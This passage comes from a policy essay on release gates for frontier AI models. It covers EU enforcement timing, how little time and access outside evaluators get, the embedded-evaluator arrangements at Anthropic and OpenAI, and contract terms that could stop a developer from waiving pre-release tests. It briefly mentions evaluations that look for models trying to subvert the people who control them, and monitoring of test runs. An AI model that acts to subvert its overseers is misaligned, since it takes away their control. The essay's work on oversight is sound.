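Without an urgent order, the process takes much longer. If the Commission asked for information on 8 March, allowed two weeks for the answer, obtained access to the model on 5 April and tested it for 20 business days, it would finish on 30 April. By then people would have been using the model for two months. The Commission could ask the provider to restrict or withdraw the model earlier, but a fine would take at least another three weeks and probably many months.

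The possible fine could still influence the decision in February. If a company had a turnover of €20 billion and its new model would raise sales by 10%, launching two weeks early would bring in about €77 million, while the maximum fine would be €600 million. Leaving aside costs, reputation and accidents, the waiver is profitable unless the chance of the maximum fine is above 13%. But the company only has to delay the launch in Europe. If a quarter of its sales are there, the early launch brings in about €19 million, and waiting is worthwhile once the chance of the fine reaches about 3%.

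### How strong the gate is

I think the European rules are arguably the strongest legal check on releasing frontier models in Europe or the United States. The American state laws that survived have no equivalent of the acceptance decision, and their penalties are far smaller than the EU's 3% of turnover. The US government took Claude Fable 5 off the market faster than the Commission is likely to act, but it had no published condition for releasing a model.

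One objection is that the developer is the first to judge its own model. It writes the acceptance criteria, chooses the margin and makes the decision, and the kind of pressure that made Boeing's staff play down MCAS could influence each of these. The AI Office can check the result better than most outsiders, because the Model Report must include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's behaviour from each relevant evaluation. The public sees much less, because developers have to publish only a summary, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

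I think the other objection, that enforcement may come after the release, is more serious. The developer can submit the report on the day of the launch, which leaves the AI Office no time to read it first. This matters most if the developer publishes the model's weights, because published weights cannot be recalled. The urgent order would solve this problem only if officials learned of the unfinished test in time and were confident enough to act on incomplete evidence against a large American company.

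They also need enough people. The AI Office was adding 38 staff as enforcement began, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. It also launched a confidential channel for whistleblowers. In the example, a message through that channel in late February could do more to stop the launch than a complete Model Report on 1 March.

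## Contracts that could stop a release gate from being waived

In the European example, the company launched when the external evaluator was halfway through its test. The evaluator had no right to make the company wait, but a contract could give it that right. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, said in Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* (December 2024) that without "hard constraints", a company that wants to stay competitive can easily persuade itself to cut its tests short.

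Companies routinely accept binding constraints when they borrow money or buy a business, but no frontier developer appears to have announced a contract that lets an outside evaluator, customer or investor hold back a model. OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general come closest, but they protect the veto of a committee within OpenAI's own structure.

### What evaluators get now

External evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, points out in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that companies give access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this leads to short testing periods and limited access. An evaluator that complains about having only five days to test a model may not be given access next time.

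Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model, down from weeks. They often share one connection with other testers, and the developer limits how many requests it accepts. Suppose a test needs 3,000 runs, and five teams share a connection that allows 100 runs an hour. Each team gets 20 runs an hour and needs 150 hours, or just over six days without a break. If the teams have a week, that leaves less than a day to read the results. A contract that guarantees a number of days but not a number of runs could therefore guarantee very little testing.

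Tests are also getting more expensive because the best models score so highly on the old hacking tests that evaluators need harder ones. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder version of one popular test would require unpublished software flaws, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the test.

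More time would fix only part of this. Charnock and colleagues describe time, access to the model and information about it as partly dependent on one another. Evaluators with only a week can't make much use of detailed information about the training data. Deeper access can partly make up for a short period, because an evaluator who sees the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words needs fewer runs to get a reliable result. But some hidden flaws are very hard to find by questioning the model, however much time the evaluator has.

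Long evaluation periods require the developer to provide staff to supervise the work and may delay the launch. But they also give evaluators time to repeat a test, which can show that an alarming result was a mistake, so a model sometimes passes a long evaluation when it would have failed a shorter one. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each with at least 20 business days, and consider the middle one "clearly within reach" for developers today. At that level, evaluators could retrain the model on their own data and see how its safety filters respond.

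The investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows what happens without enough time. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days on site at OpenAI, and six in total after two further invitations, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

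*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes OpenAI's general approach to outside testing. According to a summary by the marketing company Stan Ventures, evaluators get early versions of a model and sign confidentiality agreements. OpenAI reviews their drafts to keep out proprietary or risky information, and pays them in money or subsidised computing power regardless of what they find. Like the auditors in Illinois, evaluators may still hope to be hired again, but those with other income can worry less about that. METR, for example, raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, though it still needs developers to give it access.

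### The promises of September 2026

On 12 September, Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. According to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have offices, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

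The right to publish was the hardest part to negotiate. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could say, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can still require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can publicly object to them without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, for example, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish.

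Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for an authority that can give the bank orders, while METR's team works for a nonprofit that Anthropic chose, and can only offer its opinion.

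OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the people who control them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

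NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what those employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If an employee told Apollo that managers had shortened a test, Apollo would therefore have difficulty publishing that account.

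OpenAI did concede some useful rights. It may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Zvi thinks the evaluators are good choices and their work is valuable, but he also thinks OpenAI has not kept Altman's pledge. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher OpenAI had recently fired, recalls asking colleagues why the company was negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more.

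None of this work could have affected the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched the day after announcing the programme. OpenAI had released its previous flagship 75 days earlier, and at that pace a newer flagship would replace the model before a four-month assessment of it ended. Transluce's planned second assessment, in early 2027, comes closest to a release gate because OpenAI intends to show Transluce how test results inform release decisions, though Transluce would only study those decisions and would have no vote in them.

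The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September, is broader and weaker. Each company agrees to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee the rest. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls "are operating as intended" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026), and could truthfully report that they are before the tests of a new model were finished. The signatories also did not agree on a common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

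Under American law, a promise is usually a contract only if each side gives something in exchange. Altman's pledge was a public statement, and nobody gave anything in return for it, so probably nobody could enforce it as a contract.

| Arrangement | Legal form | Who could probably enforce it | Can an outsider delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's access for METR | An agreement with binding terms | Anthropic and METR | No such right announced |
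| OpenAI's terms with four evaluators | Signed agreements | OpenAI and each evaluator | No such right announced |
| Altman's pledge to match Anthropic | Public statement | Nobody, as a contract | No |
| White House Accord | Signed voluntary statement | Nobody, as a contract | No |
| OpenAI's testing agreements with the US and UK institutes | Voluntary agreements, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* | Unconfirmed | No such right announced |

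Agreements between developers and evaluators seem to bind the evaluators more firmly. If a METR employee leaked a trade secret, Anthropic could presumably sue. METR's options if Anthropic ended its access early are unconfirmed, and a court would struggle to put a price on METR's loss.

An evaluator that can publish freely still has some influence, because a damning report would hurt the company's reputation. But the report can affect a launch only if it comes out beforehand. In June 2026 Amodei called for stronger measures, including mandatory outside tests and a government agency able to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Those measures would require a new law, but a developer could sign a contract without waiting for one.

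### What contract law offers

All the tools below are common in other industries. Some developers may use them privately for model releases, but this is unconfirmed, so their use here is a proposal. The rules described are the ones American courts generally apply, and they vary between states.

The simplest contract term for this purpose is a condition, an event that must happen before a party has to perform its obligations. A bank might agree to buy a new model only if an evaluator finishes testing it before release. If the developer launches before testing is finished, the bank owes nothing and doesn't need to sue. This counters the pressure of a launch date because the developer would lose that sale by launching early. But the bank can usually waive a condition that exists for its own benefit, and it probably will if it badly wants the model.

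Waivers can also happen gradually. Suppose the contract requires 20 days of testing and the bank accepts 15 on three occasions without complaint. The developer could argue that the bank has permanently given up the other five. Lawyers guard against this with a clause under which leniency on one occasion does not waive the requirement on the next, and changes need a signed document. The clause protects well against gradual waivers and hurried agreements by phone, but courts sometimes find that the parties abandoned the clause itself by ignoring it for long enough.

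A bigger problem is that the people who made a contract can usually change it. If the developer and the bank both want the model on Monday, they can amend the contract before then to waive the gate. To prevent this, the contract must require that every amendment also be signed by an outsider who does not want the model on Monday, perhaps an evaluator or a nonprofit.

*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for frontier developers, includes a version of this among its four schemes. A single auditor tests the models of several developers, who agree to pause if any model fails. Sharing an auditor would reduce each company's fear of waiting alone. But an agreement among competitors to hold back products may break competition law, so separate contracts with the same auditor would probably be safer. An outsider's consent is also a weak safeguard if the outsider relies on the developer for income or access,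 as Chan describes.

A contract can give rights to people who did not sign it. For example, it could let a named patients' group sue if a developer releases a medical model before its tests end. This helps when none of the signatories is interested in enforcing the gate any more. Courts usually let outsiders sue only if the contract was meant to benefit them, so a promise made for "the public" may give nobody the right to sue. Unless the contract forbids it, the signatories can often remove the group's rights before the group has accepted them, relied on them or sued.

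The usual remedy for a broken contract is money, but a customer would find it very hard to prove how much it lost because a developer skipped three weeks of testing. The parties can instead agree in advance on a sum the developer owes for each skipped week. Executives who might otherwise treat skipping tests as free would then know what it costs. Courts enforce such a sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if it is a punishment. The sum needed to deter a large developer may be far more than any customer could lose, so courts might refuse to enforce it.

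If the company is willing to pay damages for breaking the contract, only a court order will stop the release. A promise not to release a model before a certain event is relatively easy to enforce, since the judge only has to forbid one act. But the order may come too late. Anthropic waited 17 days for its first injunction against the Pentagon's measures, and a developer can publish a model's weights in an afternoon. The contract would need to require advance notice of every release, so that the outside party could reach a judge first.

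Developers also sign contracts with investors, insurers and customers, and any of these could contain a gate. An investor could pay in instalments, each only after tests are finished. This would reduce the incentive to launch a model to impress other investors, as Altman reportedly did with o1. However, a company with a successful new model can often raise the money by selling shares to someone else.

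An insurer could refuse to cover harm from a model released before its tests ended. Directors might hesitate to launch without insurance, and insurers, unlike investors, lose money when a model they cover causes harm. But an insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million has no reason to care whether an accident costs $1 billion or $100 billion. The largest developers may also be able to go without insurance.

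A customer could promise not to claim compensation for late delivery when the delay is for safety tests. Boeing's contract with Southwest did the opposite by cutting the price if the regulator required more training. Because the customer would be giving up compensation, a developer may have to offer an impatient customer a discount in return for the promise.

### A gate in plain words

The draft below combines several of these tools and is only an illustration. Its parties are a developer, a group of large customers, an evaluator and a trustee. The trustee is a nonprofit with its own lawyer, and the developer has paid its fee five years in advance so that the trustee doesn't need another contract soon. "Release" means giving anyone outside the company except the evaluator access to the model, including by publishing its weights.

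1. The developer will not release the model until the evaluator has had 20 business days to test the version intended for release and has given the trustee its report.
2. A day counts only if the evaluator has the access, number of runs and computing power listed in the annex. If the evaluator is late through its own fault, the trustee can end the wait.
3. If the developer changes the model in a way that could affect the results, the evaluator decides which tests to repeat. It has up to 20 business days from receiving the changed version.
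4. If the model exceeds a limit in the annex, the developer will not release it until new safeguards have passed a test. The limits are those that applied when training began.
5. A launch date, a competitor's release or past leniency does not waive these rules. Any change needs all the parties' signatures, and the developer must publish it. The change applies only to models whose training has not yet started.
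6. The developer may give the model to government testers at any time, and will obey binding legal orders. A request is not an order. The developer will tell the trustee about either within one business day, unless the law forbids it.
7. In an emergency, the trustee may let named defenders use the model on the developer's servers for up to 14 days while testing continues.
8. The developer will give the trustee 10 business days' notice of any release other than one under rule 7. If it releases the model early, the customers' promise to spend $500 million on it ends, and the trustee may ask a court to stop the release.

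### Four kinds of pressure

Suppose the developer plans to launch on Monday 3 May 2027. The evaluator gets 20 business days with the model, so it has to receive the model by 5 April. Training runs two weeks late, and the final version is ready on 19 April. The evaluator's 20 days then end on 14 May, and the launch moves to 17 May.

The developer may be tempted to hand over an unfinished version on 5 April to start the testing period sooner. Under rule 3, the evaluator can still take until 14 May to test the final version, so this can't shorten the wait by much unless the changes were small. An early handover may well improve the testing, because the evaluator can use the first two weeks to build its tools. The weak point is the phrase "in a way that could affect the results", because the developer has to apply it honestly before anyone else knows about a change.

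Suppose a rival launches a better model on 20 April. The draft doesn't allow the developer to respond by launching early, but all the parties could still agree to cancel the contract, including the rule that changes apply only to later models. The customers may agree because they want the new model, and the evaluator because it wants to be invited back. In practice, the gate depends on whether the trustee refuses to sign. A trustee that has already received its fee can afford to refuse, though its directors may still find it unpleasant to be the only ones refusing.

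A government could push for more time or less. If officials want more, as they did with GPT-5.6, the contract allows it because it sets only a minimum. The voluntary review under President Trump's June order can run alongside the evaluator's 20 days.

If the Pentagon demanded the model for operations before the tests were finished, the developer would have to refuse unless the demand was a binding order, which it would have to obey. The contract could help the developer refuse, because the developer could truthfully say it had no power to agree. But officials can apply pressure without giving an order, as the Pentagon did when it punished Anthropic with a supply-chain label. A contract with a bank would not have prevented that.

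A rigid gate could do harm in a real emergency. If attackers began using an unknown flaw to shut down hospital computers on 12 April, and the new model was unusually good at finding and repairing such flaws, the trustee could let a few hospital security teams use it the next day. This would be risky, because the evaluator would have had only five full days with the model, but much less risky than a public launch, because the users would be few and known and the model would run on the developer's servers. A compliant trustee could call every commercial setback an emergency, but requiring it to publish its reasons afterwards would help.

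The draft would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened during testing. Hobbhahn argues that release to the public is "no longer the important barrier for harm". A 20-day wait can't prevent harm during testing, because someone has to run the model to test it. A contract could instead set conditions for the tests, such as no internet access and a monitor on every run. The trustee would need access to the company's systems to check that these conditions are met, and METR's position at Anthropic suggests that developers can grant such access.

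### What a waiver would have to cost

The inequality for waivers can help judge whether such a contract would change a company's decision. Suppose a developer has an annual run rate (its current revenue projected over a year) of $40 billion, or about $770 million a week. If 5% of that revenue depends on the new model, each week of delay costs about $38 million, and skipping the whole four-week test gains the company about $154 million.

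California's maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which the company would earn from the new model in less than four and a half hours. The maximum European fine, 3% of turnover, would be about $1.2 billion. The table shows how likely each consequence would have to be to make skipping the test unprofitable.

| Consequence of skipping the test | Cost to the developer | Chance at which the waiver stops paying | Status |
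|---|---|---|---|
| California penalty for one violation | $1 million | None, since the waiver pays even if the penalty is certain | In force |
| Maximum European fine | $1.2 billion | 13% | In force |
| Agreed damages of $43 million a week | $172 million | 89% | Proposed here |
| Loss of the customers' $500 million promise | $500 million | 31% | Proposed here |

The calculation assumes that revenue arrives evenly through the year and that the company loses the delayed sales for good. It treats the run rate as the turnover on which the EU would base its fine, and leaves out reputation, accidents and the chance that the test would have found something. It also measures the gain in revenue, although the company cares about profit. If running the model cost 60% of the extra revenue, the gain would fall to about $62 million, and a 5% chance of the EU fine would be enough to deter the company.

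The 5% share is the most doubtful figure, because a minor update might bring in almost nothing and a new flagship could support far more than 5% of sales. At 20%, four weeks would be worth about $615 million, which is more than the developer would lose even if it were certain to lose the promised $500 million. A contract meant to last several years should therefore link its sums to the developer's revenue.

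The two proposed consequences are more likely than a fine to follow a breach, because everyone can see when a model launches and the customers don't have to prove that it was dangerous. The $43 million figure assumes a 90% chance that the developer would have to pay, but a court might well refuse to enforce it. The figure is based on what the developer gains, so the customers would struggle to show that an untested model cost them anything like $43 million a week.

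The lost promise is easier to defend legally, because the customers are only declining to buy something they never agreed to buy untested. It is weaker commercially, because the same customers could order the model under a new contract once it is on sale. If those orders recovered more than about 69% of the $500 million, launching early would still pay. The customers could agree not to buy the model for six months after an early release, but this would also hurt them, since their competitors would be using it.
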